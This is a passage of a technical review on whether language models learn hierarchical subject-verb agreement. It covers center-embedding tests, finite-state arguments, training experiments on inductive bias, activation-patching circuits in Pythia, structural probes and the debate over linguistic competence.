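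With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as the students, and better on the more complex kinds of nesting. The larger model beat the students on almost every nested structure. Both models improved significantly with eight examples, which is still far fewer than the 80 practice sentences each student had seen. Lampinen pointed out that the two-example prompt also contained less information than the students' instructions.

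Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers in the order they gave them. The students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even though they had already done the practice sentences. Part of their later success may therefore have come from learning during the experiment.

The two sets of results are compatible. Lakretz and colleagues measured how models handle nested sentences without seeing examples first, and Lampinen measured how well they can handle them after a few examples. The closest human equivalent of the unprompted test is a student's first encounter with a structure. In that comparison, people are near chance, while the models do well on most combinations and fail systematically on one or two. When both are prepared, the models do at least as well as people. Neither comparison supports the claim that people have a recursive ability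 that transformers lack.

Chinchilla is also newer and much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. But size alone is unlikely to explain it. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that GPT-3, which has more parameters than either version of Chinchilla, did no better than chance without examples on the combination that GPT-2 failed on.

It is less clear what the examples do. They may bring out knowledge the model already has, for instance by signalling that the text will consist of careful, complicated sentences. But if the examples share the pattern of the test sentence, the model could also learn that the first verb agrees with the second noun and the second verb with the first. That rule works for this one pattern without recursion. The students could have learned it too, from feedback on hundreds of sentences. A researcher could separate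 these explanations by using examples in which all the nouns have the same number, since these do not reveal which noun each verb agrees with.

In a June 2026 review of this work, Lappin accepts that language models now outperform people on agreement, but doubts that they process sentences the way people do. A transformer keeps all the earlier words available, while people have limited memory, so a model's advantage on long nested sentences may come more from its memory than from its knowledge of grammar.

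### More levels, and sentences that make no sense

Both studies by Lakretz and colleagues stop at one nested clause. Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, tested up to four. A sentence with two is "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy". Of the four models tested, only GPT-4, after seeing five examples, remained highly accurate with three or four nested clauses. People have great difficulty with more than one nested clause. Hardt suggests that GPT-4 is approaching "pure competence", meaning knowledge of the rule without the memory limits that keep people from applying it.

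Hardt asked the models who did what, and knowledge of the world can help them answer. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) controlled for this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* with CenterBench, a benchmark of 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. In half of them the events are plausible, as in "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced". In the other half each noun has a verb that suits another noun, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted".

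These sentences are in the past tense, so the verb forms don't indicate number. A model instead answers questions such as "What did the cat do?" To answer correctly, it has to match each verb with its subject, which agreement also requires.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models answered directly, average accuracy over all questions fell from about 80 percent with one nested clause to between 24 and 52 percent with six. The researchers also tested each model family in a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The table gives Claude's percentage accuracy on the easy questions, which ask what someone did or who did something to whom.

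| Nested clauses | Plausible, direct | Implausible, direct | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, Claude's accuracy on plausible sentences barely changed beyond the second level of nesting, while its accuracy on implausible ones fell by nearly half. A model can therefore score well on deeply nested sentences largely by knowing which animals chase which. With reasoning, most of the gap disappeared. A model that writes down the nouns and then pairs them with the verbs in reverse order does not have to keep the whole structure in its internal activations.

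The gap probably overstates the effect of meaning. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, and a program assembled the implausible ones from other verbs. Some of the implausible sentences are also grammatically awkward. For example, one about a skunk, a lion, a bat and an elephant ends with the verbs "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared". "Echolocated" does not normally take an object, and two of the other verbs come with "at". A better control would use the same verbs in the plausible and implausible sentences.

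The hard questions ask about causes and consequences, for example "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?" Claude's scores on them are less informative about nesting because it answered fewer than half correctly even for plausible sentences with a single nested clause. Reasoning raised its accuracy on these questions at six clauses from below 20 percent to about 60 percent, but lowered its accuracy on the medium questions about implausible sentences with one nested clause from 95.0 to 82.5 percent. In some of the written reasoning, a model counted the nouns correctly and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

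Madhusudan and colleagues also report that human accuracy varied unpredictably with depth. On plausible sentences, it was 83 percent with one clause, 67 percent with two, 39 percent with three and 72 percent with four. But each figure comes from only 18 answers, with three volunteers each answering six questions about the same sentence. The rise at four clauses may be due to an easier sentence or better readers. All three models now have successors, so their scores don't show what models can do at the end of 2026, with or without reasoning.

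### Long strings and deep ones

Deeply nested sentences are also long, so a drop in accuracy with depth might only reflect length. *Unraveling Syntax* separates the effects of depth and length using small transformers trained on a grammar of nested brackets. The researchers gave a trained model some long prefixes with many completed units in a row and others with many brackets still open. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case, so the model's predictions should have been too.

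The model's error stayed low as flat strings grew longer but rose with the number of open brackets. Adding a completed stretch of text before the open brackets made little difference, even when that stretch broke the rules of the grammar. The error therefore depended mainly on how many units were still unfinished. Similarly, Lakretz and colleagues' models made fewer errors on the outer verb than on the inner verb, even though the outer verb was farther from its subject.

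The same paper includes a small arithmetic test of the commercial model GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 Instant solved all five long expressions without deep nesting, but only two of the five nested to a depth of seven, even though the deeply nested ones had fewer terms. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before answering, solved all ten in three to four minutes each, but the researchers note that it may have used a calculator or a program. The test had only ten expressions, and arithmetic requires correct intermediate results as well as correct nesting, so the results are only weak evidence about how language models handle nested sentences.

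### Why success up to a fixed depth cannot prove recursion

A model that gets every verb right in sentences with up to six nested clauses could have a recursive rule that it applies at each level. It could instead have something more limited, because a device with a fixed amount of memory can also get these verbs right.

A language is regular if a device with a fixed number of internal states can recognise its sentences by reading them one word at a time. To check agreement, such a device has to record the number of each subject that is still waiting for its verb. With k nested clauses there are at most k + 1 of these subjects, and each is singular or plural. The number of different records it might need, including the empty one, is:

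```
1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k+1) = 2^(k+2) − 1
```

| Nested clauses allowed | Subjects waiting at most | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 31 |
| 6 | 7 | 255 |

The device also has to track its position in the sentence, which multiplies these figures by a constant. The total is finite for any fixed k, so sentences of bounded depth form a regular language.

If clauses can be nested to any depth, no device with a fixed number of states can check agreement in every sentence. Seven subjects in a row, as in "the dog that the cats that the boy …", can form 2^7 = 128 sequences of singular and plural, and each requires a different sequence of verbs. A device with 100 states must end up in the same state after at least two of these sequences. It then treats the two alike, so it accepts a wrong verb after one of them or rejects a correct one.

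Only center embedding requires this growing memory. In "the farmer near the pilots behind the dogs smiles", the device has to store only whether "farmer" is singular or plural and can ignore the other nouns, however many prepositional phrases follow. Agreement tests with three or four attractors in a row therefore don't test recursion, but they are still a good test of whether a model finds the subject.

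Every experiment tests nesting only to some finite depth, so a regular language always fits the results as well as a recursive rule does. This is true of experiments on people as well as models, and it includes GPT-4's success with four nested clauses, which needs only 63 records. Hardt's phrase "approaching pure competence" therefore claims more than that result can show.

### Training on shallow sentences and testing on deep ones

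The two explanations make different predictions about depths absent from the training data. A learner that has stored a separate pattern for each depth has no pattern to apply at a new depth, while a learner that reuses one procedure should be able to handle it. A researcher can test this by limiting the depth of the training sentences, for example by numbering the grammar's nonterminals, and then evaluating the network on deeper ones. This requires training a network from scratch, since researchers can't control the depth of nesting in a commercial model's training text.

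Someya, Yoshida and Oseki (2024), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation on the Chomsky Hierarchy*, used a length-based version of this design. They trained small networks on 90,000 strings of 4 to 30 words from an artificial language, then tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical strings, some in the same length range and others of 31 to 100 words. One such language was regular, with any number of adjectives followed by a noun. Another had a series of nouns followed by the same number of verbs. In a third, each noun also had to match its verb, with the verbs in reverse order, as in center embedding.

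The table gives percent accuracy with five words per category, first for the shorter strings and then for the longer ones. The stack network has an added memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

| Language | LSTM | Transformer | Stack network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, then a noun | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Equal numbers of nouns and verbs | 100 / 66 | 100 / 55 | 100 / 100 |
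| Nested matching of nouns and verbs | 56 / 48 | 84 / 57 | 47 / 48 |

The middle row shows a difference between the networks that the shorter strings do not reveal. On the shorter strings the three networks are indistinguishable, and anyone who tested only those would conclude that all three had learned to match the number of nouns with the number of verbs. On longer strings only the stack network continued to do so. The LSTM and the transformer must have learned something that works up to about the length of their training strings. Length alone does not explain the failure, because they had no trouble with long strings of adjectives.

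Someya and colleagues conclude that language models may approximate dependencies by extending rules equivalent to regular grammars. The results on nested matching support this only weakly. None of the networks reached the researchers' 90 percent threshold even on the shorter strings, and with 500 words per category all three performed at chance. If a network has not learned the depths in its training data, tests at greater depths can't show whether it would have generalised. The stack network has the kind of memory that nesting requires, but it also failed, which suggests that training did not find a solution that the network could in principle have represented. The networks also had about a million parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to large models.

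Other experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Lakretz and colleagues mention training LSTMs on an artificial language with up to five levels of nesting. The networks failed on deeper nesting, so the shallow nesting in ordinary text can't be the only reason for such failures. Bernardy, Ek and Maraev (2021), in *Can the Transformer Learn Nested Recursion with Symbol Masking?*, trained transformers to fill in missing symbols in strings with several kinds of brackets. When they increased the nesting depth, accuracy stayed over 50 percent, well above the random baseline.

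Success at depths greater than those in training rules out a separate stored pattern for each depth, but it can't prove that a rule is unbounded. If a network trained on two levels succeeds at three and four but fails at five, it has reused something it learned, but only up to a limit. Failure is also ambiguous, because a network could apply one procedure at every level and run out of precision, as Elman's seems to have done after about three levels.

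### How much deep nesting matters

Lakretz and colleagues cite Karlsson (2007), who found that multiple center embedding is practically absent from speech and rare in writing. Natural text seldom goes beyond two levels, so a model can predict it very well with a mechanism that fails at three, and training does little to produce a better one.

People learn from the same shallow material, so testing them on three nested clauses is also a train-shallow, test-deep experiment, and they mostly fail it. Linguists usually attribute these failures to limited memory rather than to the lack of a recursive rule, and point out that someone with time and a pencil can work out which verb belongs to which noun. A model that writes out its reasoning has a similar aid, and the improvement in Claude's scores on implausible sentences is what one would expect if memory had been part of the problem. Anyone who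 excuses people's errors on these grounds would need a reason to treat a model's errors differently.

Deep nesting is rare, which also makes a model's successes more interesting, since it can't have memorised many sentences with four nested clauses. But developers also train models on program code and formulas, which often nest more deeply than any English sentence, and linguists have published many examples of center embedding. A commercial model's success at a depth that people never use is therefore not clear evidence that it generalised from shallow sentences to deep ones.

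Two levels of center embedding are enough for an agreement test meant to reflect written English, provided that the inner subject and verb are sometimes separated by other words and the test reports results separately for every combination of singular and plural. Deeper sentences can help test whether a model reuses a rule, but they are of little use for judging whether it does as well as people, who score close to chance on them.

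## From correct verbs to a grammatical rule: training experiments, internal mechanisms and the dispute over competence

A model that picks the right verb in every test sentence may still be following a different rule that gives the same answers. New constructions can expose particular shortcuts, such as those in the earlier table, but nobody can list every shortcut in advance. Researchers have therefore tried two more direct approaches. They train a network on sentences that fit two rules equally well and see which rule it learns, or they change the activations inside a trained model and see which changes affect the verb.

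### Training sentences that fit two rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, generated sentences from a context-free grammar and trained networks to change them from past to present tense, for example from "The farmer near the pilot smiled" to "The farmer near the pilot smiles". The past-tense verb doesn't show number, so the network has to supply it. In training, the subject always had the same number as the noun closest to the verb, so two rules fit the data equally well. Under the hierarchical rule, which depends on how words group into phrases, the verb agrees with its subject. Under the linear rule, which depends only on word order, it agrees with the closest noun. The test used sentences like "The farmer near the pilots smiled", for which the hierarchical rule gives "smiles" and the linear rule gives "smile".

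A second task, turning statements into questions, had the same design. "The farmer can see the pilot" becomes "Can the farmer see the pilot?", whether the rule is to move the main clause's "can" or the first "can". The rules give different results for "The farmer who can swim can see the pilot", where moving the first "can" gives "Can the farmer who swim can see the pilot?"

A learner's preference among rules that fit its data equally well is called its inductive bias. In this experiment, the biases of networks that read a sentence word by word varied with details of their design, including some with no obvious connection to phrase structure. Only tree-based networks, which were given the correct tree for each sentence, consistently followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. Networks therefore seemed to need some phrase structure built in.

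A later experiment contradicts this. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe how Ahuja and colleagues trained language models on English-like text in which every subject stood directly before its verb. The text had sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but none like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The models still preferred "is" to "are" in the second kind of sentence, although every verb in the training text had agreed with the noun directly before it. In a reply to their critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) credit the training objective. Earlier networks had learned a linear rule for questions, but networks trained on the same data by ordinary language modelling learned the hierarchical rule.

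One plausible reason is that a model that predicts every word also has to predict what follows "the key to" when the phrase is an object. It can then learn that "the key to the cabinets" behaves like "the key", and apply this when the phrase is a subject. The data therefore contains indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule.

### How predictable a subject should be

*Collocational bootstrapping*, from May 2026, examines how often particular nouns and verbs occur together, a different kind of indirect evidence. "Dog" is the subject of "bark" more often than "couch" is, so a learner that hears "the dog on the couch barks" could connect "barks" with "dog". After many such sentences, it could work out which position in the sentence the verb depends on, even without any examples in which the two nouns differ in number.

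To test this, the researchers generated 12,000 sentences for each training run. They used four templates, with a subject, a verb, and an optional prepositional phrase before the subject, after it, or both. For each verb, they ranked 30 of the 40 nouns as possible subjects and drew them with a probability that falls with rank r:

```
P(r) = K / r^α
```

K makes the probabilities add up to one, and α sets how predictable the subject is. The remaining ten nouns never appeared in a sentence with that verb. The following shares follow from the formula:

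| α | Most common subject | Second | Thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.4 | 41% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 10% | 0.003% |

The nouns in the prepositional phrases came from the same 30, each with equal probability. At α = 0, word choice therefore gives no clue about which noun is the subject. At higher values, the subject is the only noun clearly associated with the verb.

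The researchers trained small transformers with about 1.6 million parameters, ten for each of 32 settings of α. Every test sentence used the longest template, as in "By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades". There were four sets of 1,000 minimal pairs:

| Had the nouns occurred with this verb in training? | Number of the other two nouns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same as subject | About 100% at every α |
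| No | Same as subject | High at low α, falling from about 1.4 |
| Yes | Different from subject | Poor at low α, approaching 100% at high α |
| No | Different from subject | Poor at both ends, nearly perfect around 1.4 |

With very varied subjects, the networks learned that any singular noun can go with any singular verb, but not which noun matters. With very predictable subjects, they learned which noun matters but relied on particular pairs of words, so new pairs defeated them. Only in between did they manage both. (People also need variety of a kind. In two experiments that the paper cites, they learned a dependency between the first and third items of a string more easily when the middle item varied more.)

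The first row gives a reason to be cautious about test scores in general, because networks that had learned quite different things all scored about 100 percent on sentences that resembled their training data.

The researchers then extracted 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from transcripts of adults speaking to children and fitted the same formula to the subjects of the 100 most frequent verbs. The best fit was α = 1.43, very close to the networks' best value. Children could therefore use the strategy, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show they do. Children and networks trained on speech to children still make attraction errors, so a favourable α is not enough to produce reliable agreement.

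Success at α = 1.4 also doesn't show that the networks build phrases. A network could get all four templates right by making the verb agree with the noun that doesn't follow a preposition, a shortcut from the earlier table. Sentences with relative clauses would expose this shortcut, but the experiment included none.

The failure at α = 0 is harder to reconcile with the result from Ahuja and colleagues, whose models also learned by predicting words and had no decisive examples. The difference most likely comes from the training text. In the four templates, prepositional phrases never occur inside an object, so the networks could not learn about phrases like "the key to the cabinets" from sentences where they did not affect the verb. Inductive bias in these experiments therefore depends partly on what else the grammar generates, and a result from one artificial language may not hold for another.

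### Finding the parts that carry number

Ordinary text contains many sentences that fit only one of the two rules, so these experiments can't show how a model trained on such text chooses its verbs. Researchers study that by changing the model's activations while it processes a sentence.

Activation patching can show which parts of a model carry information about the subject's number. A researcher runs the model on "The guards near the doctors" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The guard near the doctors" with the activations of one part replaced by the saved ones. If the model now favours "are", although the sentence contains "guard", that part carries the information. The two sentences must have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. A grammar can produce any number of such pairs, whereas a corpus hardly ever contains both versions of a sentence.

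*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller et al., 2021) was among the first studies to apply this kind of analysis to agreement in transformers. It measured how far individual neurons, the smallest processing units in a network, affected the relative probability of the two verb forms. Larger models did not always prefer the correct verb more strongly. Models used similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures, but the study found two distinct mechanisms, and which one a model used depended on the structure of the sentence. It would be misleading to say that a model with two mechanisms had learned one agreement rule, even if it got every verb right.

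### An agreement circuit in Pythia

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, published in October 2026, followed agreement through the training of Pythia models, an open family whose developers saved copies at many stages. It covers one model with a billion parameters and ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model. A circuit is a small set of parts that together produce a behaviour. The study looked for two kinds of part, neurons and attention heads. Attention heads move information from earlier words to the current position.

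For each sentence it measures an agreement gap, G, and then two effects of interfering with a circuit:

```
G = log [ P(verb form right for this sentence)
          / P(verb form right for its counterpart) ]

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_counterpart)
necessity   = (G − G_averaged) / G
```

The counterpart is the same sentence with the subject's number changed. G_swapped is the gap after replacing the circuit's activations with those from the counterpart. G_averaged is the gap after replacing them with their average over many sentences, which removes the information about number. All the gaps are averages over many pairs.

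For the finished billion-parameter model, G was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the right form. The swap left the text unchanged but lowered G to −2.29, or odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong form. G was −3.48 on the counterpart, so the swap produced 5.77 of the 6.96 difference, a sufficiency of 83 percent. Averaging reduced G to 0.76, a necessity of 78 percent.

The circuit that produced these effects had 18 neurons and one attention head, out of about 131,000 neurons and 128 heads in the model. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns, but no more to singular nouns than to words that aren't nouns, so the model seems to detect plurals and treat everything else as singular. The head carries this information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the probabilities of the verb forms, though some adjust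 them in the wrong direction. Nearly all of the head's effect on agreement comes from one of the 256 dimensions in which it can carry information.

All the models learned agreement early. At step 512 of 143,000 they still favoured singular verbs after every subject. By step 2,000, the billion-parameter model chose the correct verb in both versions of 99.0 percent of the pairs, and at the end of training the figure was 94.8 percent. The later errors all involved attractors. The internal mechanisms changed considerably over the same period. The next table shows how many neurons at the subject were needed for necessity and sufficiency to reach 50 percent, and where the most important head was.

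| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Leading head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15 |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15 |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13 |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13 |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13 |

The leading head also changed in six of the smaller model's ten runs, and an agreement score would have shown almost none of this.

### How far the circuit transfers

The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it on other sentence patterns. If the model had a separate mechanism for each pattern, the circuit should have had little effect on the others.

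| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No other noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

This is good evidence against a separate mechanism for each pattern, at least in this model. It doesn't refute Finlayson and colleagues, who studied other models with other methods. The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, but it failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Activations taken from sentences with only one noun had little effect on the other sentence types.

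The table shows less about how the model finds the subject. In all five examples the subject is the first noun, so a head that always carried the number of the first noun would do just as well. One variation avoids this by starting with a phrase such as "At the office", and the study doesn't list it among the failures. The relative clauses are also easier than those in most agreement tests. Their verbs are in the past tense and their nouns are always singular, so the model never has to match two verbs with two subjects in number.

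Such results depend on how the researcher constructs the pairs. *Beyond Patching* cites evidence that the choice of replacement activations can affect which parts of the model appear to matter, and that a circuit found with one template does not always work for paraphrases. The transfer tests partly address this concern for Pythia, but only for the sentence types tested.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 29 languages and five families of models. Within a given model, largely the same attention heads mattered across languages whose verbs change with person and number. English resembled these languages most in the third-person singular, the only place where a regular English verb changes. The prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense", followed by a pronoun, with no other noun that could mislead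 the model. The shared heads are therefore evidence of a common mechanism for producing verb endings, not for identifying subjects. Gidi and colleagues also kept only the items that a model got right, and say that their results describe successful conjugation, not overall competence.

### What probes find, and what they miss

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property from a larger model's activations. A structural probe tries to read the whole sentence structure at once. Linguists can draw this structure as a dependency tree, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The mouse by the cat moves", one link connects "moves" with "mouse" and another connects "mouse" with "cat", so "moves" and "cat" are two links apart. The probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between activations match these counts:

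```
| B (h_i − h_j) |²  ≈  number of links between words i and j
```

Here h_i and h_j are the activations for the two words. The predicted tree is the shortest set of connections that joins all the words.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on hand-annotated web text, using activations from two 7-billion-parameter language models and BERT. They tested the probes on 80,000 sentences from small grammars, with up to three levels of prepositional phrases, center embedding or right-branching clauses. They mainly measured whether the predicted tree linked the subject to its verb.

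Putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, even when they were only adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Greater depth also lowered accuracy, but by less. In center-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest but also the closest together, and the probes detected their link more easily than the outer ones. The predictability of the words hardly affected accuracy.

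With just one prepositional phrase in the sentence, the probes tended to link the verb to both nouns, and they produced more wrong trees than correct ones. They did worse when the second noun had the same number as the subject, whereas in agreement tests models do worse when the numbers differ. The wrong link seems more likely when the verb agrees with both nouns, so the probes may be relying partly on matching number.

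The probes' errors don't prove that the models cannot tell which noun is the subject. The probes still did far better than a comparison of the raw activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which biases the probe, and that a linear probe would distort any structure the model encodes nonlinearly. The model may also be at fault, and the errors alone don't show which of these is the cause. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information it extracts. Activation patching avoids this problem because it measures how changing the activations affects the model's choice of verb.

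### The dispute over competence

In linguistics, competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. The paper argues that researchers who test language models almost always use the distinction to discount a success and hardly ever to excuse a failure.

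In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), Callegari and Simonsen argue that linguists designed their tests to reveal human competence, and that language models neither acquire language by the same mechanisms as people nor have competence in the human sense. Birds and airplanes both fly, but they do it differently, so shared behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism. On this view, an agreement test can measure a model's behaviour but can't support any conclusion about its knowledge of grammar. In *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models* (2024), Leivada, Dentella and Günther made a similar argument about "unlicensed generalizations", saying that a task that indicates some wider ability in people need not indicate it in a model.

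Their opponents have a good reply to part of this. As Futrell and Mahowald point out, linguists can't observe human competence directly either, and infer it mostly from people's judgements of sentences. If enough controlled data can support an inference to an underlying structure in a brain, they see no reason why it can't do so in a neural network. They also reject the argument that a system trained on strings of words can only learn facts about strings, since children don't receive sentence trees either. A system can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical, as a context-free grammar with probabilities is.

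Futrell and Mahowald's example is less decisive than their argument. In a test of GPT-2 with sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", the correct verb was more probable than the incorrect one for every plural subject and for 79 percent of singular ones. They also compare the same verb after different subjects, which cancels out any general preference for "are". "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, and "are" was more probable after a plural subject in 95 percent of cases. The subject's number clearly affects the verb, but the subject is again the first noun, so the figures don't rule out the shortcut of matching the verb to the first noun.

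Futrell and Mahowald cite evidence beyond such scores, including training experiments like that of Ahuja and colleagues and studies that intervene in a model's activations. They also expect brains and models to converge to some extent, reasoning that a hard problem has few solutions. Agreement by itself may be too easy for this reasoning to apply, since several shortcuts work in most sentences and a device with finite memory can handle any fixed depth of nesting. The reasoning is more persuasive for language as a whole.

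Futrell and Mahowald claim less than their critics sometimes suggest. They do not think that models replace linguistic theories or always generalise as people do. One critic, Resnik, asks why anyone would expect to find human mechanisms in the brains of aliens who had learned to write by reading all our texts. Futrell and Mahowald answer that such aliens would be worth studying even if their mechanisms were different, just as a dolphin scientist could learn from how sharks find prey. This is a reasonable defence of research on language models, but it no longer depends on the models having anything like human competence.

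The dispute is therefore narrower than the two sides' titles suggest. They disagree about whether evidence that a non-human system behaves as if it had a grammatical structure can count as evidence that it has one. If "competence" means knowledge acquired and stored as people acquire and store it, Callegari and Simonsen are right by definition, but if it means knowledge of the rules of sentence structure, regardless of what stores it, experiments can test whether models have it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that a test designed for people supports conclusions only when combined with plausible assumptions about the mechanism behind the answers, so researchers who test models have to study the mechanism too.

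By that standard, the Pythia circuit is the most relevant evidence so far. It goes beyond behaviour by showing that a model represents the subject's number, carries it across other words and uses it to choose the verb, with much the same parts in several constructions. The networks in *Collocational bootstrapping* support the other side's caution, since they scored identically on familiar sentences but had different rules. They also show how to respond to that caution, because testing them on sentences where the rules require different verb forms revealed the difference without examining the networks' internal mechanisms.

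Some researchers object that the distinction between competence and performance makes no sense for a model. Hu and Levy discuss Katzir's view that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault", because a model performs the same computation every time and extra time would not help it. This fairly described a single next-word prediction in 2023. But models that write out intermediate steps do use extra time, and writing out these steps made Claude much more accurate on deeply nested, implausible sentences. A failure without such steps is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

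Researchers also disagree about whether a rule is the right thing to look for. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) credits models with "substantial formal linguistic competence, at least in English", while noting that neither models nor people learn abstract rules perfectly. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, go further, arguing that people produce and understand new sentences by combining flexible constructions that depend on context and frequency, not by applying symbolic rules. If they are right, BERT's errors with verbs like "combat" do not make it unlike a person in principle, although people may make far fewer of them. A perfect score would not demonstrate a rule either, because a large enough stock of constructions could produce the same score.

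Agreement allows a sharper test of structure, which the Pythia study did not include. In "the farmer that the pilots admire smiles", a researcher could swap the number of "pilots" alone, then that of "farmer" alone, and measure the effect on each verb. An attention head that only carries the first noun's number would influence both verbs in the same way. If each swap affected only that noun's verb, the model would have to be tracking the two subjects separately, and the next step would be to find out whether it uses the same components for the main clause and the relative clause.
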